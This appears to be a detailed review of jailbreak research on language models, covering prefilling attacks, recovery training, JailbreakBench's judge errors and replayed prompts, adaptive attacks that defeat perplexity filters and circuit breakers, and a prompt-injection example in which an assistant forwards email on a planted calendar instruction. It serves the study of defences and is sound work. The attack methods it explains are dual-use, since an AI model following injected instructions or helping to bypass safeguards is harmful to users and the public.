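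Here $x$ is the harmful request, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to position $k$, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. In an invented example with only two possible tokens, "refuse" and "continue", the base model refuses with probability 0.10 at the first position and the safety-trained model with probability 0.96. The divergence is about 2.05. If those probabilities are 0.10 and 0.12 ten tokens later, the divergence there is about 0.002. The measured divergences for both Llama and Gemma were also much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones.

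As this would predict, the safety-trained Llama complied more often when more of a harmful answer was prefilled. With nothing prefilled, it almost never complied. It complied with 42.1% of requests after five prefilled tokens and 51.5% after ten. The rate then rose more slowly, reaching 57.0% at 40 tokens.

The account also helps explain why a little further training can remove a model's refusals. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and the model's predictions for the first few tokens changed most. Qi and colleagues repeated this kind of fine-tuning with a penalty that mainly kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's. With the penalty, the attack succeeded on 4.6% of requests instead of 88.9%.

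They think ordinary training methods produce shallow refusals because nothing in those methods rewards deeper ones. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. Training on ratings has a similar gap because the raters see only answers the model wrote itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

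Models differ in how "shallow" their safety training is, though. Llama still gave no harmful answer to 43% of requests when its answer began with 40 harmful tokens. Claude 2.1 refused or gave an empty answer to most requests on the first attempt, even when its answer already began with agreement, so its training may have affected more of the answer. Anthropic hasn't released Claude's weights, so outsiders can't repeat the token-by-token comparison on it.

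### Training a model to change course

The remedy Qi and colleagues propose is to train the model on the missing cases. They wrote examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then abruptly turns into a refusal. The text is unnatural, but it teaches the model that it can refuse after a bad start. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\bigr] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p(y' \mid x')\bigr]$$

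In the first term, $x$ is a harmful request, $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, and $r$ is a refusal. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term trains the model to answer harmless requests $x'$ as it did before. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2, and there were only 256 harmful examples.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B-Chat | After recovery training |
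|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, on the 330 instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The new training examples contained no adversarial suffixes, so the result for GCG supports the idea that suffix attacks and prefilling exploit the same weakness. However, the extra refusals in the training data may also have helped.

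But these attacks were not adapted to the defence. The prefilled words came from the same kind of harmful answer as the training examples, and none of the tests went beyond the 100 tokens covered in training. Standard GCG still optimised only for an agreeable opening, which is no longer enough against a model that has learned to refuse after starting to comply. An attacker who knew about the defence would probably look for a different kind of opening, or optimise for text deeper in the answer. The model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

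A simpler version of the idea puts the examples in the prompt. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) first tried examples that paired harmful questions with plain refusals. These did not help Vicuna-7B, where a six-token prefill succeeded on 92.5% of requests without the examples and 93.7% with them. When the example answers instead began by agreeing and then turned to a refusal with a word such as "however", the rate fell to 15.0%. On Mistral-7B the rate fell much less, from 95.4% to 63.1%.

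Xue and colleagues also combined prefilling with three older handwritten jailbreaks. On a smaller set of requests to Vicuna-7B, with their defence in place, prefilling alone succeeded 10% of the time, but the combinations succeeded 72% to 78% of the time. The defence's examples also made most of the models refuse many harmless questions.

### Anthropic withdraws prefilling

The company that runs a closed model can take the simpler step of no longer accepting prefilled answers, as Anthropic has done on its newer models. Its current developer reference, *Create a Message*, still defines prefilling but warns that models that don't support it return an error.

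Claude models stopped supporting prefilled answers with the 4.6 generation. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), by the software company Agno, gives this cut-off. *I tried two patterns of Structured outputs with the Claude API* (2026), a Classmethod article for developers, lists Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 as models that no longer support prefilled answers. Anthropic's reference still includes three models from the earlier 4.5 generation, two of which the company plans to retire by January 2027.

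Safety may not have been the only reason. Anthropic had already noted, in a later version of its prefilling guide, that prefilling did not work with extended thinking, a mode in which Claude reasons at length before it answers.

The 2024 results suggest that without prefilling, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 2.1 would have completely resisted the study's remaining attack, the transfer attack. That attack would still have succeeded on 96% to 100% of requests to Claude 2.0, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Removing prefilling blocks an easy attack, but it doesn't make the model less likely to continue a harmful answer if another method gets it to start one.

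Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, don't have this option. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computer controls its input and can write the start of its answer with very little code. They can also switch off any filter around the model and delete protective examples from the prompt, so a defence against prefilling has to be in the weights.

### Open-weight models in 2026

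Most open-weight models had no such defence by early 2026. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026), Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine of FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, tested 50 models from six developers with 23 kinds of prefill. Their main test set has 179 harmful requests, focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The researchers tried five versions of each kind of prefill, for a total of 115 attempts per request. For comparison, they also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. Repetition alone broke some models. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests without a prefill. An answer counted as a success only if two judge models both rated it as strongly helpful for the harmful purpose.

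When the attacker could try all 23 kinds, the success rate was close to 100% on nearly every model. For five of six large recent models, the best single kind succeeded on between 74% and more than 90% of requests. The sixth, Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, complied with 75% of requests even when the attacker could try every kind. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones in the same family.

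Adapting the attack to the model changed the result here, too. The best general prefill worked on about 32% of requests to Qwen3-Next Thinking. A prefill that Struppek and colleagues wrote for that model worked on 54.8%, and a further adjustment raised this to 83.8%. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B complied with 25% of requests in one set-up and at least 99% in another.

Prefilling can also make a model less capable, which limits the технique's value to an attacker. In the set-up that jailbroke GPT-OSS most often, general prefills usually lowered the model's accuracy on a mathematics test by 10 to 54 percentage points, from 96.2%. A prefill tailored to the model lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points and produced longer harmful answers.

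These success rates depend on what Struppek and colleagues counted as a success. For reasoning models, they counted harmful instructions in the reasoning text even when the final reply was a refusal. This is reasonable for open-weight models, whose users can read the reasoning, but it would overstate the risk from a service that hides it. The requests were also fairly general, and the team didn't check whether the instructions would work. They do see progress in the newest models, and the main example is Qwen3-Next Thinking, which resisted general prefills.

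Research on deeper refusals has continued, though not always to counter prefilling. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that the beginning of the output largely determines the rest and try to use this. Their model assesses what the user wants, writes an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and then replies. Reinforcement learning rewards it for the right decision at the end of a conversation.

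In harmful multi-turn conversations, this training raised Llama-3.1-8B's average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4%. But on MHJ, a collection of jailbreaks written by people, the share was only 58.5%. The trained model also refused more harmless requests. Its refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% on one test and from 30.0% to 54.4% on another.

The main experiments don't include prefilling, and the design may offer little protection against it. Ma and colleagues found that when they forced the decision to be a refusal, the reply was safe every time, even before training. If the written decision affects the reply that strongly, someone who runs the model themselves could presumably get an unsafe reply by writing the opposite decision.

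## JailbreakBench: recounting the success rates and replaying saved prompts

Andriushchenko and colleagues reported a 100% success rate for most of the models they attacked, based on 50 requests with GPT-4 as the judge. JailbreakBench is a public benchmark from the same year. Its team ran the random-search attack on a new set of requests with a different judge and found success rates between 78% and 93%. They also saved the successful prompts and replayed them against models with added defences, where some of the rates dropped to zero. The recount largely confirms that the attack works, but the replays are much weaker evidence that the defences work, because nobody reran the search against the defended models.

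### What the 100% counts

If the 50 requests were a random sample, 50 successes would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 94%. That one-sided limit is the rate $p$ at which a perfect score would have a 5% chance. The usual two-sided 95% interval uses 2.5% instead, which gives

$$p = 0.025^{1/50} \approx 0.93$$

But the requests were not a random sample, and neither limit allows for AdvBench's narrow range of topics, which is the bigger worry.

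The comparisons with earlier attacks are less reliable than the 100% itself. The study's summary covers 14 models. Seven have no earlier result listed, and for another five the earlier rate comes from different requests, in some cases with a different judge as well. Only Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo have earlier rates on the same requests. Their rates rose from 92% and 94% to 100%, a difference of four requests for Llama-2-7B and three for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both earlier rates come from an attack that rewords each request persuasively, with up to ten attempts per request.

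If an attacker keeps trying until GPT-4 gives an answer a 10, some of the recorded successes may be GPT-4's scoring mistakes. To check for this, Andriushchenko and colleagues had three more judges score the answers from their strongest attack on ten models. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, matched GPT-4's 100% success rate on all ten. The refusal-phrase rule and Llama Guard 2 gave at least 86% on every model. The ten include no Claude model, and agreement between judges can't rule out an error they share. For example, GPT-4 and the refusal-phrase rule both counted Claude 2.1's empty outlines as successes.

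Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that even an answer that scores 10 isn't always useful to an attacker. They point out that an attacker can ask follow-up questions, and in one example Claude 3 Sonnet added much more detail when asked. They didn't measure how often this works or whether the extra detail was correct.

### How often judges agree with people

In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) compared six judges with human labels before choosing one. Patrick Chao also led the work on PAIR. The team includes all three EPFL researchers, so the benchmark is not an independent check of their attack, though anyone can download the prompts and labels.

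The comparison used 300 answers, of which 200 were replies to attack prompts (100 from PAIR, 50 from GCG and 50 from the EPFL attack). The other 100 came from a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Three experts labelled each reply to an attack, agreeing about 95% of the time, and the majority label counted as correct.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on 2,000 answers from four open models. Two of the researchers labelled each answer without knowing which attack or model had produced it. They counted an answer as a jailbreak only if it was both harmful and relevant to the request.

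In the table, a false positive is an answer that the judge labelled a jailbreak but the people did not. The first three columns of figures come from JailbreakBench and the last three from Boreiko and colleagues.

| Judge | Agreement | False positives | Missed jailbreaks | Agreement | False positives | Missed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase rule | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | – | – | – |
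| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | – | – | – |
| Llama-3-70B, JailbreakBench prompt | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 84% | 3% | 42% |
| HarmBench judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 92% | 4% | 18% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 77% | 8% | 52% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 89% | 10% | 13% |

JailbreakBench's percentages imply that 110 of its 300 answers were real jailbreaks. GPT-4 misjudged 29 of the 300 and Llama-3-70B misjudged 28, so they were about equally accurate. The team chose Llama-3-70B because anyone can download it, whereas GPT-4 is expensive to query and OpenAI can change it. They also banned competitors from using the judge while building an attack or a defence, since a method tuned to one judge can score well by exploiting that judge's mistakes.

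The refusal-phrase rule looks worse here than it would in a real jailbreak test. When a model answers a harmless question, the rule counts the answer as a jailbreak because it contains no refusal. That error can't happen when every request is harmful. The harmless questions also account for many of the HarmBench judge's false positives, which probably explains why that judge did so much better in the second comparison.

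JailbreakBench's own judge erred in the opposite direction. With the same prompt, it missed 5.5% of jailbreaks in one comparison and 42% in the other. Boreiko and colleagues think the judge model, Llama-3-70B, often doesn't recognise which topics are harmful. When they listed harmful topics in the prompt, it missed only 6% of jailbreaks, but its false positive rate rose from 3% to 10%.

### The success rates on 100 requests

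JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. The team took 18 from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or the competition that preceded it, and wrote the other 55. They avoided duplicates and requests that a model couldn't fulfil in text. Each harmful request has a harmless counterpart on the same topic.

The models answer at temperature zero and write at most 150 tokens. Attackers may not change the system prompt or prefill the answer, so JailbreakBench can't confirm the Claude results. The table groups the EPFL attack's results by the source of the requests.

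| Model | All 100 requests | 18 from AdvBench | 27 from HarmBench | 55 new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 89% | 100% | 96% | 82% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 90% | 100% | 93% | 85% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 78% | 89% | 81% | 73% |

On the AdvBench requests, the attack still succeeded every time against three of the four models, so the new judge is not the main reason the overall rates fell below 100%. Most of the failures were on requests the team had written itself. On Llama-2, eight of the ten failures were on these requests and the other two were on requests from HarmBench.

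Chao and colleagues attribute the lower rates on new requests to the different mix of topics. The benchmark has as many requests about tailored legal or medical advice, and as many about government decisions, as it has about malware. The judge may also lower the rates. It is instructed to reject an answer if the request isn't harmful, so if it misclassifies a request for tailored advice as harmless, it will record a failure even when the model complied.

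The two sets of judge errors lead to very different corrections. If $t$ is the true success rate, $f$ the false-positive rate and $m$ the share of jailbreaks the judge misses, the measured rate is

$$\text{measured} = t(1-m) + (1-t)f$$

Correcting for the judge's error rates in JailbreakBench's own comparison raises the success rate from 90% to about 95% on Llama-2, and from 78% to about 80% on GPT-4. The 42% miss rate that Boreiko and colleagues found can't apply here, because it would limit the measured success rate to 58% even if every attack succeeded, and the measured rate on Llama-2 was 90%. A judge's error rate evidently depends on the answers being graded, so a tester can't take an error rate from one study and apply it to another.

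Sample size is a smaller problem, but it still limits what the table can show. A result of 90 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 95%, so the attack's rates on Vicuna, Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 are too close to rank. The GPT-4 figure is lower than the 96% in the EPFL study, but that study tested the attack on the earlier November 2023 version of the model.

The other attacks did far worse on the better-protected models. PAIR succeeded on 69% of requests to Vicuna, 71% to GPT-3.5 and 34% to GPT-4, but on none to Llama-2. GCG reached 80% on Vicuna and only 3% on Llama-2, even though the PAIR paper had reported 54% for GCG on the same Llama model. Chao and colleagues suggest that harder requests and a stricter judge explain most of the drop. The requests can't be the main cause, because GCG succeeded on only one of the 18 taken from AdvBench. The main cause must be the judge,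 the shorter answers or some other detail of the set-up. Because the same attack on the same model can produce such different results, success rates from different papers are risky to compare.

### What the query counts leave out

JailbreakBench also records how many times an attack queries the target model. The EPFL attack averaged 2 queries per request on Vicuna, 3 on GPT-3.5, 25 on Llama-2 and about 1,000 on GPT-4. These averages look very low compared with the 10,000 queries that one full run of random search can take.

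The query counts are low because most of the work was done before counting started. Chao and colleagues state that the counts omit the queries used to tune the template and to find the suffix from which each search began. Suppose that preparation took 20,000 queries (an invented number) and each request then took 25. The average would be 20,025 queries per request for a single request and 225 for 100 requests. With thousands of requests, it would get close to 25.

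Counting preparation wouldn't change the comparison with GCG, which used 256,000 queries per request, or 25.6 million for the whole benchmark. Preparation can't plausibly have taken that many. The comparison with PAIR is less certain. On GPT-3.5, PAIR averaged 30 queries per request and the EPFL attack averaged 3, a difference of 2,700 queries over 100 requests. Preparation could easily have used more than that.

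Boreiko and colleagues run into the same problem when they measure attacks by computing effort, because looking up a ready-made jailbreak counts as zero effort. They also argue that attacks that rely on ready-made templates and suffixes are short-lived, because developers can train new models to refuse them.

In JailbreakBench, the most popular template from a website where users shared jailbreaks worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna and on none to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had patched it because it was so well known. They also report that GCG's success rate on GPT models fell to about 5% after they released their saved prompts, again probably because of patches. Such patches stop people from copying known prompts, but not from writing new templates.

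### How an adaptive attack becomes a fixed prompt set

The benchmark keeps every successful prompt in a public archive, with the model's answer and the judge's verdict. This makes results easy to check, and within two months other researchers were using the prompts in their own work. But the EPFL researchers found each suffix by searching against a model with no extra defence, so anyone who replays it against a defended model is testing a fixed prompt that was not adapted to that defence.

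Chao and colleagues ran this kind of replay on five defences. None of the five changes the model's own parameters:

- The perplexity filter blocks improbable text, such as gibberish, and uses Llama-2-7B to measure the probability.
- SmoothLLM makes ten copies of the prompt, randomly changes 10% of the characters in each, and collects ten answers. It then returns an answer that matches the majority, so if most copies lead to refusals, the user gets a refusal.
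- Erase-and-Check deletes tokens from the prompt, here up to 20, and runs a safety classifier on each shortened version. If the classifier flags any of them, the prompt is blocked.
- Synonym substitution replaces each word with a synonym with a probability of 5%.
- The last defence deletes every word that isn't in an English dictionary.

The table gives the success rates of the saved EPFL prompts, each replayed on the model it came from.

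| Added defence | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |
| Perplexity filter | 88% | 73% | 61% | 70% |
| Deleting non-dictionary words | 91% | 0% | 11% | 46% |
| SmoothLLM | 68% | 0% | 4% | 56% |
| Erase-and-Check | 24% | 25% | 8% | 10% |
| Synonym substitution | 2% | 0% | 5% | 5% |

A high number in this table settles the matter. If old prompts still work on 73% of requests to Llama-2 behind a perplexity filter, the filter has failed, and a better attack could only make it look worse. A low number leaves the question open. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all attacks available to someone who knows about the defence $D$, and $a_0$ is the saved one, then

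$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \text{ASR}(a, D) \;\ge\; \text{ASR}(a_0, D)$$

Replaying saved prompts gives only a "lower bound" on the worst case, as Chao and colleagues note. They recommend attacks tailored to each defence.

Reading the table as a ranking would be misleading. Synonym substitution did best of the five on average, but it changes only about one word in twenty. Its success is more likely due to the fragility of the saved prompts, which Sun and colleagues also found when they replayed the published suffixes, than to the strength of the defence.

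The results for Llama-2 fit this explanation. The template had never worked on that model without a suffix, and any defence that garbles the suffix returns the success rate to 0%. On Vicuna, where the template alone had succeeded on 98% of the EPFL requests, deleting non-dictionary words made no difference. GPT-3.5 is an exception, because SmoothLLM reduced the rate to 4% even though the template alone had worked on all 50 requests. The altered characters must have disrupted the template as well.

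Erase-and-Check's results may come more from its classifier than from deleting text. It cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 69% to 0%, even though PAIR's prompts are readable rewordings with no suffix to erase. The classifier was the original Llama Guard, which missed 61% of the jailbreaks in JailbreakBench's comparison of judges. But that comparison tested it on answers, while Erase-and-Check used it to classify prompts.

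Zheng and colleagues adapted their example-based attack to SmoothLLM and succeeded on at least 80% of requests to Llama-2-7B, the model on which the saved prompts scored 0%. Their requests, judges and type of attack all differ from JailbreakBench's, so the gap between the two numbers doesn't measure how much adaptation adds. But the 80% result shows that SmoothLLM doesn't make Llama-2 safe.

A defence can also look good by making the model refuse everything, which is why JailbreakBench includes harmless requests on sensitive topics. Without any added defence, Vicuna refused 9% of them, while Llama-2, which had a reputation for robustness, refused more than 60%. The three defences in the main comparison (the perplexity filter, SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check) didn't raise these rates much.

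Chao and colleagues hope developers will train models on the archived prompts. That could make the models safer, but developers who do so can no longer use the same prompts to test those models.

### Rerunning the search against a perplexity filter

Boreiko and colleagues built a filter, measured how many of the original random-search prompts it stopped, and then let the search adapt to it. The replays don't include this last step.

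Their filter is a much simpler language model than Llama-2. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a collection of a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. It then slides along the prompt and scores every stretch of eight tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

Here $P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})$ is the share of times that token $w_{n-1}$ is followed by $w_n$ in the collection. The filter blocks the prompt if any stretch scores above 38,276, a limit that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text.

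In an invented example, a stretch of eight tokens contains seven adjacent pairs, each with a probability of one in a thousand, so its perplexity is 1,000. If one pair instead has a probability of one in a billion, the perplexity rises to about 7,200 and the stretch still passes. With two such pairs it reaches about 52,000, and the filter blocks the prompt. Ordinary writing can therefore pass with an occasional odd pair, but a random suffix can't, because nearly all of its pairs are odd.

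Because the filter scores short stretches separately, the ordinary English in the rest of the EPFL prompt can't hide the suffix.

The team tested ten open models on 300 HarmBench requests, using HarmBench's judge and Llama-2's safety-oriented system prompt throughout. To adapt the attack, they kept a change to the suffix only if it improved the score and the new prompt passed the filter, and they drew replacements from common token pairs. Their first attempts to adapt it were weaker, and a tester who stopped there would have overrated the filter. They settled on this version after talking to the EPFL researchers.

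| Model | Original attack, no filter | Original attack, filtered | Adapted attack, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 82% | 0% | 63% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 0% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemma-7B | 46% | 0% | 45% |
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 0% | 95% |
| Average of all ten models | 89% | 0% | 82% |

If the team had only replayed the original prompts, it could have reported a perfect defence on all ten models. After adaptation, six of the ten lost three percentage points or less. The requests, models and judge are the same in every column, so the search explains the difference between the last two columns.

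In one example on Llama-2-7B, the original suffix had a perplexity of about 12 million by the filter's measure. The search produced an adapted suffix with a perplexity of about 36,000, just low enough to pass the filter, though it was still far from normal English.

The filter had less effect on attacks that produce readable text, but those attacks succeeded much less often even without it. PAIR's success rate averaged 13% with or without the filter constraint, and AutoDAN's averaged 19% after adaptation. A tester who dismissed random search because gibberish is easy to spot, and relied on readable attacks instead, would have greatly overestimated these models' robustness.

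Gemma-7B's 46% is another reason for caution about the original 100%. Andriushchenko and colleagues had broken that model on all 50 requests, but without a system prompt. When Boreiko and colleagues used the safety prompt, Gemma often began with the target word and then immediately refused. The new requests and the new judge may also have lowered the rate. But Boreiko's team saw this behaviour only with the safety prompt, and they gave the search up to 100,000 steps, ten times the EPFL limit.

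On 50 of the requests to Llama-2-7B, the filter lowered the success rate from 90% to 62% and raised the computation needed for a typical attack by about half. The team also tried a filter that used Llama-2's own probabilities. The adapted attack again reached 62%, but it needed four and a half times as much computation as with the simple filter. Boreiko and colleagues warn that a tester with a fixed computing budget might run out before the attack succeeds and take the failure as evidence of robustness.

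A stricter limit protects better. When the team set the filter to pass only 95% of ordinary text, the adapted attack could hardly exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. But the filter disadvantages people whose writing doesn't resemble the collection, which is officially English only. Even at the lenient setting, it rejected 29% of the 300 requests when the team translated them into German, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish, but only one request in English.

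## Circuit breakers and eleven other defences, retested by adaptive attackers

Boreiko and colleagues defeated one kind of filter by letting the attacker search again. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, published adaptive attacks on twelve defences, most of which failed in at least 90% of test cases. One of the twelve was a training method called circuit breakers. Its developers had reported in June 2024 that it withstood attacks not used in its training, but a retest a month later raised two of the attack success rates they had reported from 15.7% and 9.6% to 100%.

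### How circuit breakers work

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model break down partway through a harmful answer, so that safety would not depend on the model refusing at the start. Andy Zou had also led the work on GCG, and Andriushchenko co-authored the circuit breakers paper.

Circuit breakers act on a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Zou and colleagues reasoned that the representations behind a harmful answer don't depend on the prompt that led to it, so a defender who disrupts them shouldn't need to foresee the prompt.

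Training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers. For models that already refuse, the researchers deleted the requests and kept only the answers, so that training would reach the state a model is in after its refusal has failed. The other set contains text that the model should handle as before, such as ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound harmful. The procedure runs the model beside a frozen copy of the original and compares their representations of the same text:

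$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(h(x_s), h'(x_s))\bigr) \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h(x_r) - h'(x_r) \rVert_2$$

Here $h$ is the original model's representation, $h'$ is the representation of the model being trained, $x_s$ is a harmful answer and $x_r$ is text from the other set. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

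Suppose a representation has only two numbers, and the original model gives (3, 4) for a harmful sentence. If the new model gives (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96, so the rerouting loss is high. If training moves the new model to (4, −3), the cosine and the loss are both zero, and the new model can no longer use the original representation to continue the sentence. If the original model gave (3, 4) for harmless text instead, training would pull the new model back towards it. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with equal weight on the rerouting loss and the loss for harmless text.

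### What the developers tested and claimed

Zou and colleagues applied the method to chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and tested them on HarmBench's requests. The table gives some of the attack success rates. The attack on input vectors alters the vectors that represent tokens, as the CAT training method does.

| Attack | Mistral-7B | With circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers |
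|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Altered input vectors | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The results for prefilling are impressive, since prefilling gets round the kind of shallow refusal that Qi and colleagues described. When the researchers prefilled a harmful opening on the defended Llama-3, its representations began to diverge from the original model's while it was still processing the prefilled words. The defence made Llama-3 only slightly less useful. Its score on a test of conversation fell from 8.05 to 8.00, though it refused 6.2% of a sample of harmless requests from real users, up from 2.2%.

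Zou and colleagues called the method "attack-agnostic" and presented it as an alternative to patching one attack after another. They limited the claim to harmful content in single-turn conversations. When they trained on one category of harm, protection in another category depended largely on how similar the two were.

The attacks in the table were new to the model, but none was designed specifically to defeat rerouting. The team also chose its training settings using fixed attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. There are ten tests, and some of the attacks are strong, but they are unadapted in the sense used for the GCG results on Llama-2.

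### The retest with altered vectors

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted the reported success rates for attacks that alter the model's input vectors. Earlier research on other kinds of model indicated that such attacks should always succeed if the attacker can change the vectors without limit. A success rate of 9.6% therefore suggested that something was wrong with the attack.

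The two researchers, at the Technical University of Munich, made three changes:

1. They replaced the optimiser, which was very sensitive to its step size, with one that uses only the sign of each gradient. They left the step size alone.
2. They started the search from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of "x" characters. With the old start, the model often produced the agreeable opening that the attack aims for and then simply wrote more x's.
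3. They generated an answer after every five steps of the attack, up to 20 answers per request, and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

The new optimiser and starting point together raised the success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3. Generating additional answers raised both rates to 100%. Part of that last increase comes from counting more generously, but the first two changes needed no extra resources and multiplied the original rates by about four and five. Schwinn and Geisler hadn't tuned any settings. They also read a sample of the answers and found one that the judge had wrongly labelled harmful. This didn't affect the success rate, because other answers to the same request were harmful.

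The same attack also reached 100% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and an ordinary Mistral-7B. These results show that the original 9.6% came from a badly configured attack, but not whether circuit breakers help, because every model tested failed.

Defenders can reasonably object that this attack requires the model's weights, since nobody can type an altered vector into a chatbot. An attacker with the weights could instead fine-tune the refusals away, as Qi and colleagues did to Llama-2 with 100 examples. Schwinn and Geisler concede that their attack is unrealistic against closed models and recommend it mainly as a sanity check. Their retest did not overturn the low success rates for PAIR, GCG and prefilling.

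The 2025 retest by Nasr and colleagues used text prompts that anyone could type, and it also succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. An attacking model wrote the prompts and learned from its failures. Each prompt's score depended partly on the probability the defended model assigned to the harmful text, which a closed model's interface may hide. The result answers the objection about impossible inputs, but it doesn't show how well the same search would work with only the model's answers.

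### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Only two of the twelve defences in the 2025 study, circuit breakers and an optimised safety prompt called RPO, target jailbreaks. The study tested the other ten against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that a model reads for a user. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to list the people invited to a meeting, and the assistant might forward an email because an attacker wrote an instruction to do so in the calendar entry.

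The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection. Jailbreak content is usually dangerous to the public, whereas an injected action may be ordinary, such as sending an email, and wrong only because the user didn't ask for it. A model can't avoid such actions by learning which topics are harmful, so a method like circuit breakers has little harmful content to act on.

Injections are easier to score than jailbreaks. In AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks with tools such as email, calendars and chat, a program can usually check whether the attacker's action took place. This avoids most of the problems with judges that affected the jailbreak results, although Nasr and colleagues found some cases where this check also failed.

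Results on one problem don't necessarily apply to the other. The results for the twelve defences are strong evidence about how researchers test, because both fields rely on fixed prompts, but they are direct evidence on only two jailbreak defences.

### One loop and four kinds of attack

All the attacks in the study repeatedly generate candidate prompts, score them, select the best, and update the method for generating new ones. The EPFL random search also fits this description.

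Nasr and colleagues used four versions:

- **Gradients.** This was standard GCG, which they ran only against RPO. They consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend working with text directly.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model proposes a prompt, sees the result and its score, and tries again, five times per session. After many sessions, training adjusts the attacking model's own parameters. The attacker also received the section of each defence's paper that explains how the defence works.
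- **Search.** A language model rewrites promising prompts from a varied pool, and another model scores the results from 1 to 10. The limit was 800 queries per scenario.
- **People.** More than 500 took part in an online contest.

The score from 1 to 10 shows progress before any attempt succeeds, as log-probabilities did for random search. Against Data Sentinel, one of the defences, the reinforcement-learning attacker failed almost completely at first. A tester who stopped at that point would have recorded the defence as successful, but the attacker then found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly improved them.

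An attacker that learns from a score may also learn to exploit it. Against another defence, StruQ, the attacker found that repeating a phrase many times made the model likely to repeat it. This earned a high score but was not evidence about the defence, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Results for the twelve defences

The table compares each defence's result under an earlier or fixed attack with its result under the adaptive one. The AgentDojo figures are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. The fixed attack in the AgentDojo tests is a template that comes with the benchmark.

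| Defence | How it works | Earlier or fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Adds an optimised safety prompt | – | 98% |
| Circuit breakers (jailbreaks) | Disrupts harmful representations | 3.8% and 9.8% on average | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% |
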